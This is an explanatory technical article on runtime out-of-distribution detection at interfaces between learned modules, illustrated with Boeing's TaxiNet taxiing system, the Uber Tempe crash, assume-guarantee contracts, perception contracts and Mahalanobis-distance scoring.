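# Runtime out-of-distribution detection at interfaces between learned modules

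## Why a module can fail when its input comes from another module

A modular AI system consists of parts, called *modules*, that engineers train or build separately and then connect. In a self-driving car, one module may turn camera images into a list of nearby objects, another may predict where those objects will go, and a third may choose a path between them. An *interface* is the point where one module's output becomes another module's input, and a *message* is the value that crosses it, such as an object list, a position estimate, a text instruction, or a vector of features. The *upstream* module produces the message, and the *downstream* module receives it.

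Learned modules work well on inputs like their training data but often badly on others. An input is *out-of-distribution* (OOD) if it is unlike the training data by some stated measure. The measure has to be stated because researchers have no agreed definition of OOD data, as Sinha, Sharma and colleagues point out in *A System-Level View on Out-of-Distribution Data in Robotics* (2022). Runtime OOD detection at an interface means testing messages while the system operates, before or as the downstream module uses them, and raising an alarm when a message differs too much from what that module can handle.

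### The running example: a taxiing aircraft

Boeing's experimental system TaxiNet keeps an aircraft on the centre line of a runway while it taxis. A neural network takes images from a forward-facing camera on the right wing and estimates two numbers from each: the cross-track error, which is the aircraft's distance from the centre line in metres, and the heading error, which is the angle between the aircraft's heading and the line. Only these two numbers pass across the interface to a controller, which turns them into a steering angle. *Closed-loop Analysis of Vision-based Autonomous Systems* (2023) describes this loop, which repeats with a new image after the aircraft moves. TaxiNet has since become a common test case. *Scenario-based Compositional Verification of Autonomous Systems with Neural Perception* (2025) uses it and counts any position more than 8 m off the line, or any heading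 more than 35° off, as a failure.

The steering rule can be very simple. For a Cessna 208B taxiing at 5 m/s, *Verification of Image-based Neural Network Controllers Using Generative Models* (2021) gives

$$\phi = -0.74\,\hat{p} - 0.44\,\hat{\theta}$$

where $\phi$ is the steering angle and $\hat{p}$ and $\hat{\theta}$ are the network's estimates of position and heading error. The rule returns an angle for any two numbers at all. Suppose the network's position estimate is always 2 m too high and its heading estimate is correct. The steering angle reaches zero when the aircraft points straight down the runway and the estimate reads zero, and at that moment the aircraft is 2 m to one side of the line. Boeing's requirement was 1.5 m. The controller has done exactly what it should with its input, and the message it receives, zero and zero, is the most ordinary one there is.

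Fremont, Chiu and colleagues (2020), in *Formal Analysis and Redesign of a Neural Network-Based Aircraft Taxiing System*, tested TaxiNet in a flight simulator. Each run lasted 30 seconds and began up to 8 m from the centre line and up to 30° off the right heading. To pass, the aircraft had to come within 1.5 m of the line in the first 10 seconds and stay there. In more than 4,000 runs, it passed 55.2% of the time and left the runway 9.1% of the time. The researchers then reran the failures they had found, using the true values instead of the network's estimates. The aircraft passed every time, so the wrong estimates accounted for all of those failures.

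TaxiNet's controller is an easier case than many because it is handwritten, so it has no training data for its inputs to depart from. It relies only on the two numbers being close to the truth. A learned controller could also fail on messages that are correct but unusual. For example, if its training runs all stayed within 2 m of the line, it might steer badly when given a true reading of 7 m.

### What reaches the downstream module

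Let $P$ be the distribution of images that the camera takes and $f$ the upstream network. For each image $x$ from $P$, the downstream module receives only $m = f(x)$, whose distribution depends on the network as much as on the runway. Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) point out in *Fixes That Fail* that even if engineers keep a test set fixed, a change to an upstream model changes the inputs of every model below it. The distribution of $m$ can therefore shift while $P$ stays the same, and it may also stay the same when $P$ shifts, if the network copes with the change. A developer can also create a mismatch before the system first runs, by training a controller on true positions from a simulator and then connecting it to a network that only estimates them.

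The most familiar source of distribution shift is a change in the environment. Fremont and colleagues found that TaxiNet did badly in the dim light of early morning, and also about 1,450 m down the runway, where a second runway crosses and obscures the markings. Its results were erratic on clear afternoons because the aircraft's own shadow moved across the image, and the fluctuations disappeared when the researchers turned off shadows in the simulator. Retraining on more varied images raised the pass rate to 82%. A version trained on more evenly spread conditions reached 83%, and the aircraft left the runway in only 0.6% of runs, but this version still could not handle the intersection.

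An upstream module can also err when its inputs follow the training distribution. Sinha and colleagues note that a model can still predict badly on rare inputs in this case, because a finite training set contains few examples of them. The controller cannot distinguish these errors from those caused by a change in distribution. An estimate that is 3 m wrong has the same effect on the steering whether it was caused by a new kind of shadow or by one that was rare in the training set.

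The system's own actions can also lead to inputs that a module handles badly. *Discovering Closed-Loop Failures of Vision-Based Controllers via Reachability Analysis* (2022) traces many of TaxiNet's failures to positions near the runway's edge. When the aircraft is close to the edge and points away from the centre, less of the runway fits in the image and the network's estimates go wrong. A modest error early in a run can therefore steer the aircraft to a position where the errors are larger. Successive messages in such a loop are not independent draws from a fixed distribution, which complicates any statistical test of them.

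The remaining source is maintenance. Engineers retrain or replace an upstream module, usually because the new one is better.

### When a better module makes the system worse

Wu and colleagues showed that a better module can do harm. They built a detection system of a kind found in self-driving cars. An upstream model compares the left and right images from a pair of cameras and estimates each pixel's disparity, which is how far it shifts between the two views. A fixed procedure converts disparity to depth and produces a three-dimensional cloud of points, in which two downstream models detect cars and pedestrians. The researchers replaced the disparity model with one that had a lower average error (1.21 against 1.28) and retrained the detectors on its output.

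Car detection got slightly worse with both detector designs that Wu and colleagues tried. Average precision on three-dimensional boxes, where higher is better, fell from 39.91 to 38.75 with the first design and from 33.64 to 32.78 with the second. For pedestrians, it fell from 34.42 to 27.64 with the first design and stayed at about 43 with the second. They call this a *self-defeating improvement*, in which a module improves by its own measure but at least one downstream module gets worse, even after retraining.

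Their explanation splits the downstream model's excess error into three parts. Let $v$ be the upstream model and $w$ the downstream model that training produces, and let $R$ be the expected loss on the downstream task. Let $w^*$ be the best possible downstream model, $w^\dagger$ the best one that has to work from $v$'s output, and $w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}}$ the best of those that the chosen type of model can represent. Then

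$$R(w \circ v) - R(w^*) = \big[R(w^\dagger \circ v) - R(w^*)\big] + \big[R(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v) - R(w^\dagger \circ v)\big] + \big[R(w \circ v) - R(w^\dagger_{\mathcal{H}} \circ v)\big].$$

The first bracket is the error due to what $v$ gets wrong or leaves out. The second is the error from using a type of model too limited to exploit $v$'s output, and the last is the error from having limited training data. Lowering $v$'s loss on its own task does not necessarily reduce any of them.

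The car detector probably suffered from the first. The new disparity model was more accurate within 20 m (error 1.21 against 1.32) but less accurate beyond 40 m (1.20 against 1.12), and most cars in the data are far away. The pedestrian result is more surprising because the test counted only pedestrians within 20 m, where the new model was better. However, the detector had also trained on distant pedestrians, whose point clouds had become noisier. When the researchers trained it only on nearby pedestrians, the new disparity model helped with both designs.

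Retraining removes the shift that an interface check is meant to detect. Once the detectors have learned from the new messages, those messages are the training distribution, so a check that compares the two will detect no shift even though accuracy has dropped. If the engineers replace the upstream model without retraining the detectors, the check can detect the change, but it can't determine whether the change is an improvement.

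### Three types of shift, and one that messages can hide

Statisticians classify distribution shifts by which part of the relation between inputs $x$ and correct answers $y$ has changed. Sinha and colleagues illustrate three types with a delivery drone. In *covariate shift*, $p(x)$ changes but $p(y \mid x)$ does not, as when a vision model trained on daytime images is used at night. In *label shift*, $p(y)$ changes but $p(x \mid y)$ does not, as when a pedestrian detector is moved to a country with more pedestrians. In *concept shift*, the process linking $x$ and $y$ changes, as when worn actuators make a learned model of the drone's motion inaccurate.

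At an interface, $x$ is the message and $y$ is the true state that the downstream module needs. The constant 2 m error from earlier is a concept shift because the same message now corresponds to a different true position. The messages may still stay around zero, as they always have. A check that only compares current messages with past ones cannot find this error, however good its statistics. Detecting it requires other information, such as the image, a second sensor, or a prediction of the aircraft's position.

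### Silent failure and failing safely

In the standard vocabulary of dependable computing, set out by Avizienis, Laprie and Randell in *Dependability and its Threats*, a service failure occurs when the service a system delivers deviates from correct service. A failure is *silent* when a module passes on a wrong output with no sign that anything is wrong. Ordinary software often crashes or logs an error. Leest, Gerostathopoulos and colleagues observe in *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025), a study of how 37 practitioners monitor such systems, that learned systems in commercial use tend to fail by making wrong decisions instead. They add that a change in the data may come from a broken processing job or from the season, and neither its source nor its size shows whether an alarm about it requires action.

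*Failing safely* means detecting the problem in time and moving to a state or behaviour known to be acceptable, which might be a halt for a slow aircraft on an empty runway. An aircraft that rolls at 5 m/s and points 10° off the line drifts sideways at about 0.87 m/s, so it uses up its 1.5 m allowance in about 1.7 seconds. *Reconciling Safety Measurement and Dynamic Assurance* (2024) separates two events in a similar taxiing system, the breach of the permitted offset and the later departure from the runway. An alarm that comes too late to prevent the breach may still prevent the departure. The same analysis lists two possible causes of the breach, obscured runway markings and a malfunction of the controller. A check on the network's messages may detect a problem caused by the markings, but it can't detect a controller malfunction because the controller acts after the message has passed.

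A fatal crash in Tempe, Arizona, shows how little time to react a modular system can have. On 18 March 2018, an Uber test vehicle struck and killed a woman pushing a bicycle across the road. The US National Transportation Safety Board's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reconstructs the last seconds from the vehicle's data. The perception software classified each detected object as a vehicle, pedestrian, bicyclist or "other". Path prediction combined the object's previous positions with a likely goal based on its class. Whenever the class changed, the software discarded the previous positions.

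Radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, and the software classed her as a vehicle. Over about the next four seconds, it repeatedly switched her class between vehicle, "other" and bicycle. After each change, it restarted its prediction of her path, and for most of that time it predicted that she would either stay still or travel along the neighbouring lane. It did not place her fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before impact. The system then withheld braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it feared false alarms, and sounded an alert 0.2 seconds before the car hit her at 39 mph. It had reported no sensor or system failure during the trip.

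The NTSB named the human operator, not this design, as the probable cause. She was looking at her phone and would probably have had time to react had she been watching the road. The software also made no allowance for people crossing away from a crosswalk, so the lost positions were one of several defects. Uber later changed the system to keep those positions. The case still illustrates an interface failure, because "a stationary vehicle" and "a bicycle in the next lane" are both normal messages but the sequence was abnormal. The object had changed class twice by 4.2 seconds before impact and then changed several more times. A check on the sequence might have caught this seconds before impact, though nobody tested one.

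### An unwritten contract

All these cases depend on an assumption that engineers seldom write down. In software design, a *contract* is a statement that if a part's inputs meet some condition, its outputs will meet another. Most learned modules have only an implicit and brittle contract, which is that they perform well if the data in use follow the same distribution as the training data. That condition is hard to verify and rarely holds. If the check at the interface is itself a trained model, it can also fail silently on inputs far from its own training data, possibly the same inputs that cause the module it guards to fail.

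For the taxiing aircraft, engineers therefore start by stating a requirement. At a minimum, the position estimate must not stay more than 1.5 m from the true position, since a constant error larger than that puts the aircraft outside its limit. Engineers can't measure this error directly during a run, so they need a score that rises when the estimate is likely to be wrong and that they can compute from the messages or the images behind them. They then have to choose an alarm threshold and decide what the aircraft does after an alarm, given that it may have less than two seconds. Finally, they run tests that deliberately include shadows, intersections and faults, because a check that has raised no alarms during months of normal taxiing may not work.

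## Stating what a module may assume about its inputs

A contract states a condition on a module's inputs, called the *assumption*, and a condition on its outputs, called the *guarantee*. For most learned modules, the contract is implicit. To replace it, engineers need an assumption that a program can check before the next message arrives. They can derive it from the downstream module, learn it from data or write it by hand.

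### The assume-guarantee rule

Contracts let engineers reason about one part of a system at a time. Păsăreanu, Mangal and colleagues (2023), in *Assumption Generation for the Verification of Learning-Enabled Autonomous Systems*, apply this idea to TaxiNet on an airport taxiway. They divide the system into $M_1$, the controller and the aircraft's motion, and $M_2$, the camera and the neural network. They want to prove property $P$, that the aircraft stays within the limits of 8 m and 35°.

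Let $\langle A, M, P \rangle$ mean that any system that contains $M$ and satisfies the assumption $A$ also satisfies $P$. The assume-guarantee rule is

$$\frac{\langle A, M_1, P \rangle \qquad \langle \text{true}, M_2, A \rangle}{\langle \text{true}, M_1 \parallel M_2, P \rangle}$$

where $M_1 \parallel M_2$ is the two parts running together. If both claims above the line are true, so is the claim below it. Suppose $A$ is "the position estimate is never more than 1 m wrong". For the first claim, an engineer has to prove that the aircraft stays on the taxiway whenever its estimates are that good, which requires only the steering rule and the equations of motion. For the second, the engineer has to prove that the network's estimates really are always that good. The word "true" means that this second proof can't rely on any further assumption.

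Nobody knows how to do the second proof for a network like TaxiNet, which has 24 layers. Tools that prove properties of neural networks work only for networks of modest size, and even then cover only part of the input space. A faster tool would not be enough, because the proof would also need a mathematical description of every image the camera could take, including all the shadows and worn paint.

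Runtime monitoring replaces the missing proof. Sokolsky, Zhang and colleagues (2016), in *Monitoring Assumptions in Assume-Guarantee Contracts*, change the specification from "$A$ implies $G$", where $G$ is the guarantee, to

$$(A \Rightarrow G) \;\wedge\; (\neg A \Rightarrow \text{Alarm}).$$

Engineers prove before deployment that the system satisfies $P$ whenever the assumption $A$ holds, and a monitor checks $A$ while the system runs. Together, these guarantee only that the system will satisfy $P$ or raise an alarm, so its safety also depends on how early the alarm comes and what happens next.

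Whether the monitor can detect a violation also depends on where it is placed. Sokolsky and colleagues give the example of a program that computes the length of a journey from GPS readings. Each line of input should hold a timestamp, a latitude between −90 and 90 and a longitude between −180 and 180, and the timestamps should never decrease. The monitor checks the values after the program has read them. One version of the program reads its input number by number, and another reads it line by line. If the line breaks disappear, the first version still works, but the second treats the whole journey as one line, reads only the first point and computes a wrong distance. The monitor raises no alarm because the one point it receives is valid.

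TaxiNet has a similar problem. Its developers normalise the network's outputs so that they always lie within the safe limits of 8 m and 35°. A range check that uses those limits can never raise an alarm, even if the aircraft is about to leave the taxiway.

### Deriving the assumption from the controller

The *weakest assumption* is the one that an upstream module satisfies exactly when the whole system is safe with that module in place. A stricter assumption causes alarms in runs that would have ended well, and a looser one lets failures through. Păsăreanu and colleagues compute the weakest assumption without examining the network.

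They start with a coarse model of the aircraft. Its position is in a left, centre or right band, where the centre band extends 2.7 m to each side of the line. Its heading is left, straight or right, where "straight" covers about 11.7° to each side. The network can therefore send nine different messages, and the controller responds to each by going straight, turning left or turning right. The researchers first confirm that the aircraft is always safe when every estimate is correct. They then let the estimates take any value and compute the assumption in four steps:

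1. Combine the controller, the motion model and the safety property into one state machine that covers every possible sequence of events, with error states for leaving the taxiway or turning too far. Hide any events that the monitor won't observe.
2. Work backwards from the error states. If the aircraft's next movement leads to an error whatever the network reports, count the state before it as an error too.
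3. Merge the states that the monitor can't tell apart. If any one of them is an error, count the merged state as an error.
4. Allow all sequences that the controller and aircraft can never produce, since they do no harm, and then delete the error state.

The remaining state machine is smaller and accepts only safe sequences of messages. The researchers build two versions. One uses both the estimates and the aircraft's true positions. It can't normally run during operation, because a system that had the true positions wouldn't need the network. The other uses only the estimates, so it can run as a monitor.

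This monitor has seven states and can receive nine different messages. Suppose the aircraft begins in the centre, pointing straight ahead, but the network reports that it is in the left band. The controller turns right, which in the model puts the aircraft in the right band, pointing right. The monitor raises no alarm yet because the aircraft can still recover, but only a left turn will now keep it on the taxiway, and only three of the nine messages make the controller turn left. If the next message is "centre, straight", the monitor raises an alarm, although it would have accepted the same message one step earlier.

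The monitor can do this without the true position because it has a starting point and a model of the motion. Each message determines the steering command, and in the model each command has only one result, so the monitor is effectively tracking the aircraft by dead reckoning. Its seven states match the seven combinations of position and heading that the modelled aircraft can reach. But if a gust of wind pushes the real aircraft sideways, the monitor will keep checking messages against the wrong position. The safety proof applies to the model, and to the real aircraft only as far as the model is accurate.

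The method can handle finer divisions. With 101 position bands instead of three, the network has 303 possible messages, and the model of the controller and aircraft has 92,709 states. The monitor has only 301 states, and computing it took about 82 seconds on a laptop.

The main drawback is the number of alarms. To estimate it, the researchers measured the network's errors on 11,108 images and put them into a probabilistic model of the system. With the monitor in place, the modelled aircraft never broke either safety rule, but the probability of an alarm approached 1 as the run got longer. It rose with both networks they tried, though much more slowly with the more accurate one. Alarms are frequent because the network makes many errors. According to the published error rates, when the aircraft was in the left band, the network placed it in the centre 68% of the time. For an aircraft in the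 right band and pointing right, the rates imply that about 26% of messages would trigger an alarm. The monitor keeps the system safe by stopping it often, which is acceptable only if stopping is safe and causes little disruption.

The version that uses true positions is still useful for testing because it gives a requirement for each image whose true position the engineers know. When the aircraft is in the right band, the estimate must be one of the three that lead to a left turn if the aircraft points right, but six of the nine estimates are acceptable if it points straight. This is more lenient than requiring the correct estimate every time. Păsăreanu and colleagues prove that a network that always met these requirements would satisfy the second premise of the rule, though tests on a sample of images can't establish that a network always meets them.

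### Learning which errors a controller can tolerate

The weakest assumption takes no account of the errors that a network actually makes. A *perception contract* combines data about those errors with the controller's tolerance for them. Miao, Darir and Mitra (2026), in *Correcting Learning-based Perception for Safety*, describe it as a function $M$ that gives, for each true state $x$, a set $M(x)$ of estimates. Let $h(x,e)$ be the estimate that the perception module produces in state $x$ and environment $e$, such as fog. Let $g$ be the controller and $f$ the motion of the vehicle. Let $R$ be a set of safe states that the vehicle can always remain in if it receives suitable commands. The contract has two conditions, which apply for every $x$ in $R$ and every environment it covers:

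$$\text{Conformance: } h(x,e) \in M(x) \qquad\qquad \text{Correctness: } f(x, g(y)) \in R \ \text{ for every } y \in M(x).$$

Conformance means that the set $M(x)$ includes every estimate the module produces. Correctness means that the controller keeps the vehicle in $R$ whenever it receives any estimate in the set. Enlarging $M(x)$ makes conformance easier and correctness harder. If the module's real errors are larger than the controller can tolerate, no contract satisfies both conditions, and the engineers have to improve one of the modules or restrict where the system operates. *Refining Perception Contracts* (Li, Yang and colleagues, 2023) presents an algorithm that refines a contract using both data and the safety requirement, and applies it to an aircraft landing by camera and a drone flying through a series of gates. The algorithm produces a testable statement of the states and conditions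 in which the manoeuvre is safe, and can also find conditions that threaten safety, such as a low sun.

Even a perfect perception contract can't serve as a monitor, because evaluating $M(x)$ requires the true state. Miao and colleagues therefore reverse it. For an estimate $y$, they compute the *preimage*

$$M^{-1}(y) = \{x : y \in M(x)\},$$

which is the set of true states that could have produced $y$. The controller then acts as if the riskiest state in this set that also lies in $R$ were the true one. For example, if an estimate of 20 m to the car ahead could come from any true distance between 14 and 23 m, the controller brakes as it would at 14 m. The researchers prove that the vehicle stays in $R$ if two things are true. The preimage must always contain the true state, and any command that is safe in a riskier state must also be safe in a less risky one.

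In practice, they had to learn the preimage from about 5,000 pairs of true states and estimates. They used a Bayesian neural network, whose weights are random, so repeated queries give a spread of answers. They tested the method on a simulated car that had to keep its lane and its distance from the car in front. Three road shapes, six kinds of weather and three controllers gave 54 scenarios. The car completed all of them safely when it had perfect information. With real camera-based detectors, it completed only the nine in clear weather, and the other 45 ended in a collision or a lane departure. The correction made 33 of those 45 safe. The car took on average 2.8% longer than with perfect information.

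The method corrects many errors, but the 12 remaining failures show the limit of a learned contract. In each, the true state was at some point outside the learned set, so the proof no longer applied. On held-out data, the set contained the true state 91.2% of the time. In the remaining cases, the controller received a wrong set with no warning.

*Learning-based Inverse Perception Contracts and Applications* (2023) describes a related method that learns a bound on the error of each perceived value so that the downstream module can compensate. Like the preimage, this method depends on the learned bound being correct.

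### When the downstream module is also a network

Engineers can analyse the rules of a handwritten controller, but a trained one has only its weights. Ahmed, Gao and Rajan (2024), in *Inferring Data Preconditions from Deep Learning Models for Trustworthy Prediction in Deployment*, tried to derive input assumptions from those weights. Their tool, DeepInfer, adapts the *weakest precondition* used in ordinary programming, the least restrictive condition that must hold before a statement runs to guarantee a given condition afterwards. For example, if a program sets $y = 2x + 1$ and $y$ must be at least 5, the weakest precondition is $x \ge 2$.

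DeepInfer starts with a condition on the network's output, which in the tests was a value of at least 0.95, and works back one layer at a time. Each layer multiplies its input by a weight matrix $W$, adds a constant vector and applies a simple nonlinear function. DeepInfer reverses the nonlinear function and then uses a least-squares inverse of the weights, $(W^{\mathsf T}W)^{-1}W^{\mathsf T}$, to get a condition on the layer's input. That condition then applies to the output of the previous layer. At the first layer, this gives a condition on each feature of the data.

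This only approximates a weakest precondition. Many different inputs can give a layer the same output, and an inequality changes direction when multiplied by a negative number, so the conditions at the first layer don't guarantee anything about the output. DeepInfer instead uses them as a statistical signal. It counts how often the validation data violate the condition on each feature and uses the average count as a threshold. It then compares the counts for new data with this threshold to label the prediction correct, incorrect or uncertain.

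Ahmed and colleagues tested DeepInfer on 29 small networks trained on four tables of data, such as medical records and loan applications. They report a recall of 0.98 for the more accurate networks. This recall is the share of correct predictions that the tool accepts, but an interface check has to catch the wrong ones. For one network that predicts diabetes, DeepInfer accepted 118 of 119 correct predictions and 33 of 34 wrong ones. For one network trained on bank customers, it accepted every prediction, including 1,062 wrong ones. It caught the largest share of errors on another bank network, where it rejected 550 of 1,024 wrong predictions and 533 of 1,092 correct ones, which is only slightly better than rejecting half of the predictions at random.

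These results show that the precondition DeepInfer infers for a trained network is a poor alarm, even on tables with at most 28 features, but they don't rule out a useful one. Ahmed and colleagues suggest that their approach could extend to images and text by extracting features first, but they haven't tested this.

### Comparing modules with each other

Large perception systems often have several modules that describe the same scene, and their outputs should agree. If a detector that uses lidar (a laser-based distance sensor) reports an object, a camera-based detector should usually report it too. Antonante, Nilsen and Carlone (2022), in *Monitoring of Perception Systems*, call such a check a *diagnostic test*. It can be used without knowing how the modules work.

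When the two detectors disagree, at least one is probably wrong, but the test can't show which. Antonante and colleagues therefore combine many tests in a *diagnostic graph*, which links each test to the failures that could affect its result. An algorithm searches for the smallest set of failures that would explain all the results. Suppose a third module fuses the two lists of objects, and a second test compares the fused list with the camera's. If the lidar and camera disagree but the camera and the fused list agree, the smallest explanation is a lidar failure.

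Diagnostic tests can also check one module's output against physics or against its earlier outputs. The vehicle's estimated movement between two scans should not exceed what the vehicle can do, and an obstacle should not disappear from the output while it is still in view.

The main weakness is that a test can pass because both modules have made the same mistake. If both detectors miss a pedestrian, their lists agree. This is more likely when the modules have similar training data. A second network trained on TaxiNet's images might fail in the same morning light as TaxiNet.

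The probabilistic version of the method can hide this problem. Let $f_i$ be 1 if failure $i$ has occurred and 0 otherwise. Let $p_{d,i}$ be the probability that the test detects failure $i$, and $p_{a,i}$ the probability of a false alarm for it. Antonante and colleagues model the probability that the test passes as

$$\Pr(\text{pass}) = \prod_i (1-p_{d,i})^{f_i}\,(1-p_{a,i})^{1-f_i}.$$

If the test detects each detector's failure with probability 0.9 and never gives a false alarm, the formula gives a 10% chance of passing when one detector fails and a 1% chance when both fail. The chance falls because, in the formula, a second failure is another chance to raise an alarm, but two identical failures may leave the test nothing to detect.

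Antonante and colleagues nevertheless found this model effective in tests of the method on Baidu's Apollo driving software in a simulator. Some of their monitors detected failures early enough to stop the car before an accident, and they typically ran in less than 5 milliseconds. The method works best when the modules it compares fail for different reasons, so adding a different type of sensor usually helps more than adding a second network.

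### A contract for the taxiing aircraft

The two numbers that TaxiNet sends are simple enough for engineers to write a contract by hand. Suppose that the aircraft taxis at 5 m/s, receives a message every half second and can turn by at most 10° per second. Let $\hat p_k$ and $\hat\theta_k$ be the position and heading estimates in message $k$, with signs chosen so that a positive heading moves the aircraft towards positive positions. A contract might require that:

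- **Range:** $|\hat p_k| \le 5$ m and $|\hat\theta_k| \le 20°$.
- **Rate of change:** $|\hat\theta_k - \hat\theta_{k-1}| \le 8°$. The aircraft can turn 5° between messages, and the other 3° allow for noise.
- **Relation between the numbers:** $\big|\hat p_k - \hat p_{k-1} - 2.5\sin\tfrac{\hat\theta_k + \hat\theta_{k-1}}{2}\big| \le 0.5$ m. The aircraft travels 2.5 m between messages, so its average heading determines how far it should have moved sideways.

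These limits are illustrative. Engineers would set real ones from the aircraft's dynamics and records of normal runs. The range is narrower than the 8 m and 35° of TaxiNet's normalised outputs because otherwise the first condition could never fail.

The relation can catch errors that the other conditions miss. If one message gives a position of 0 m and the next gives 1.5 m, both with a heading of 0°, each message is normal by itself. But an aircraft that points straight ahead can't move 1.5 m sideways, so the monitor raises an alarm. A shadow that makes the estimates jump could trigger the same alarm.

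Slower errors are harder to detect. Suppose the network freezes and keeps sending 1 m and 10°. At that heading, the aircraft should move 0.43 m sideways between messages, which is within the 0.5 m tolerance. Over two seconds, it should move 1.74 m, so comparing messages two seconds apart would reveal the fault. However, small heading errors also accumulate over longer periods. A constant error of 2° adds up to 0.87 m over five seconds, so the tolerance has to increase to allow for it.

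If the constant 2 m error from the running example is present from the start, the monitor misses it whatever the period, because the error cancels out when the monitor subtracts one position from another. If the error instead grows by 0.1 m per message, it reaches 2 m after ten seconds without ever violating the half-second condition.

### Values and accuracy

Messages with the constant error satisfy all three conditions because the conditions concern the messages' values, whereas the guarantee depends on their accuracy. To keep the aircraft within 1.5 m of the line, the controller needs something like $|\hat p_k - p_k| \le 1$ m, where $p_k$ is the true position. Engineers can use this condition in proofs and in tests with labelled images, but not in a monitor, because $p_k$ is unknown during operation.

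An accurate message can also violate a condition on values. If the aircraft joins the taxiway 7 m from the line and the network reports 7 m, the range check raises an alarm. This could be a false alarm with TaxiNet's handwritten steering rule, but it is justified with a learned controller that has never trained beyond 2 m. A contract on values can protect a downstream module from unfamiliar inputs, while a contract on accuracy protects the system from wrong ones. Engineers should state which they intend, because the same alarm may call for different responses.

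A second sensor gives partial evidence of accuracy. Suppose a satellite receiver measures the aircraft's position with an error of up to 2 m. If the network's error is within its 1 m limit, the two measurements differ by at most 3 m, so a larger difference proves that at least one of them has violated its contract. A difference of 3 m or less doesn't prove that the network is within its limit, because its estimate could be 5 m off while the receiver is 2 m off in the same direction. To confirm that an estimate is within 1 m, engineers need a reference considerably more accurate than that, and they might not need the network if such a reference were always available.

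### Messages that are hard to specify

Position and heading have units and physical limits, but many messages between learned modules don't. An image is a grid of brightness values, and every image passes a range check on those values. The engineers need the picture to show a taxiway in light the network can handle, but that condition can't be expressed simply in terms of pixels. A program can check the format and vocabulary of a text instruction, but "Turn left at the second junction" passes both checks whether or not there is a second junction. A vector of learned features is even harder to check, because its individual numbers usually have no agreed meaning, and retraining the upstream module can change what each one represents.

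Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose changing the interface so that a contract becomes possible. They consider vehicles and robots that use foundation models, which are large, general-purpose networks such as language models. They would have the model produce an explicit description of the scene, with objects, positions and relations, and concentrate the checks on that description. They argue against trying to verify the whole model because it is too large and random and has no precise specification.

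In one proposal, the contract for a module's output defines its format, the names of objects, the coordinate system and units, the period for which a statement is valid, and how to represent uncertainty. A perception module that outputs "pedestrian" should also report its evidence, how uncertain it is, and the conditions under which its predictions are reliable. If its assumptions fail or its uncertainty is too great, it should report "unknown" or a degraded status.

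Because learned modules will sometimes be wrong, Zheng and colleagues allow contracts to be probabilistic or set-valued. A probabilistic contract for TaxiNet might require the position estimate to be within 1 m of the truth for 95% of messages in daylight. No single message can violate this contract, so a monitor would have to judge a series of them. At two messages per second, the contract also permits an average of one error larger than 1 m every ten seconds. Under a set-valued contract, the network would send a range of positions that should contain the true one, and the controller would have to be safe for every position in the range. A wider range is more likely to contain the true position, but it may leave the controller with no useful action.

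Zheng and colleagues present an agenda without experiments, and they acknowledge that these contracts aren't formal guarantees by themselves. The network that turns images into descriptions can still be wrong, and its errors will carry over into the contracts. It also has to report "unknown" when it should, which helps only if the downstream module responds cautiously. Uber's perception software, for example, could class an object as "other", but the car still didn't slow down in time.

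An explicit description also leaves out information, which is one reason developers often connect modules through images or learned features instead. At those interfaces, they can still specify a message's size, its timing and the version of the module that produced it. To check the content, they usually have to rely on statistical scores of how far a message lies from the training data.

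## Scoring messages by their distance from the training data

When engineers can't write rules for a message, they can compare it with earlier ones. They collect a *reference set* of messages from normal operation and fit an out-of-distribution (OOD) score to it. While the system runs, a program computes the score of each new message and raises an alarm if the score exceeds a limit. The main scores differ in what they assume about the shape of the reference set. These scores are more necessary for learned features than for positions and headings.

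### The Mahalanobis distance

In an invented example, the taxiing aircraft's messages have a mean of zero in normal runs, with standard deviations of 2 m for the offset from the centre line and 5° for the heading error. The correlation between them is −0.8. It is negative because an aircraft on the positive side of the line is usually steering back, which gives it a negative heading error.

The *Mahalanobis distance* measures how far a message $m$ lies from the mean $\mu$, taking into account how the numbers vary together. Its square is

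$$D^2(m) = (m-\mu)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(m-\mu), \qquad \Sigma = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -8 \\ -8 & 25 \end{pmatrix},$$

where $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix. Its diagonal holds the two variances, and the other entries are the correlation times both standard deviations. To fit the score, engineers compute the mean and covariance of the reference set and invert the matrix once. Each new message then costs about $d^2$ multiplications if it contains $d$ numbers.

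Suppose the network outputs (3, 7.5), meaning 3 m and 7.5°. Each number is 1.5 standard deviations from its mean, so the message passes any reasonable range check, but its squared distance is 22.5. If normal messages follow a Gaussian distribution, their squared distances follow a chi-square distribution with two degrees of freedom, so only 1% exceed 9.21 and about one in 77,000 reaches 22.5. The message (3, −7.5) has numbers of the same size, but its squared distance is only 2.5, which 29% of normal messages exceed.

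The offset contributes $1.5^2 = 2.25$ to the score of 22.5. At an offset of 3 m, the expected heading is −6° with a standard deviation of 3°, so a heading of 7.5° is 4.5 standard deviations above that and contributes $4.5^2 = 20.25$. The aircraft appears to be 3 m from the line and still moving away. That may be true, for example after a gust of wind, so the alarm shows only that the message is unusual.

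For classifiers, *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks* (2018) introduced a version that works on the network's features, the internal numbers from which it computes its answer. Let $h(x)$ be the features of input $x$. The method fits a mean $\mu_c$ for each class and one covariance matrix for all classes, and uses the distance to the nearest mean:

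$$s(x) = \min_c\,(h(x)-\mu_c)^{\mathsf T}\,\Sigma^{-1}(h(x)-\mu_c).$$

*Igeood* (2022) notes that the covariance matrix often has no inverse when there are many features. The usual substitute is a pseudo-inverse, which ignores directions in which the reference set never varied. If two features were always equal in the reference set, a message in which they differ gets no penalty for the difference. Adding a small constant to the diagonal of the matrix before inverting it fixes this problem.

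A more common failure occurs when the features don't follow a Gaussian distribution. In *Mahalanobis++*, Müller and Hein (2025) tested the score on 44 image classifiers. They set the limit so that 95% of familiar images passed, then measured the percentage of unfamiliar images that also passed. This *miss rate* averaged 42.5%. On one set of unfamiliar images, it was 58.2% for a strong classifier and 31.3% for another that was slightly less accurate at classifying images.

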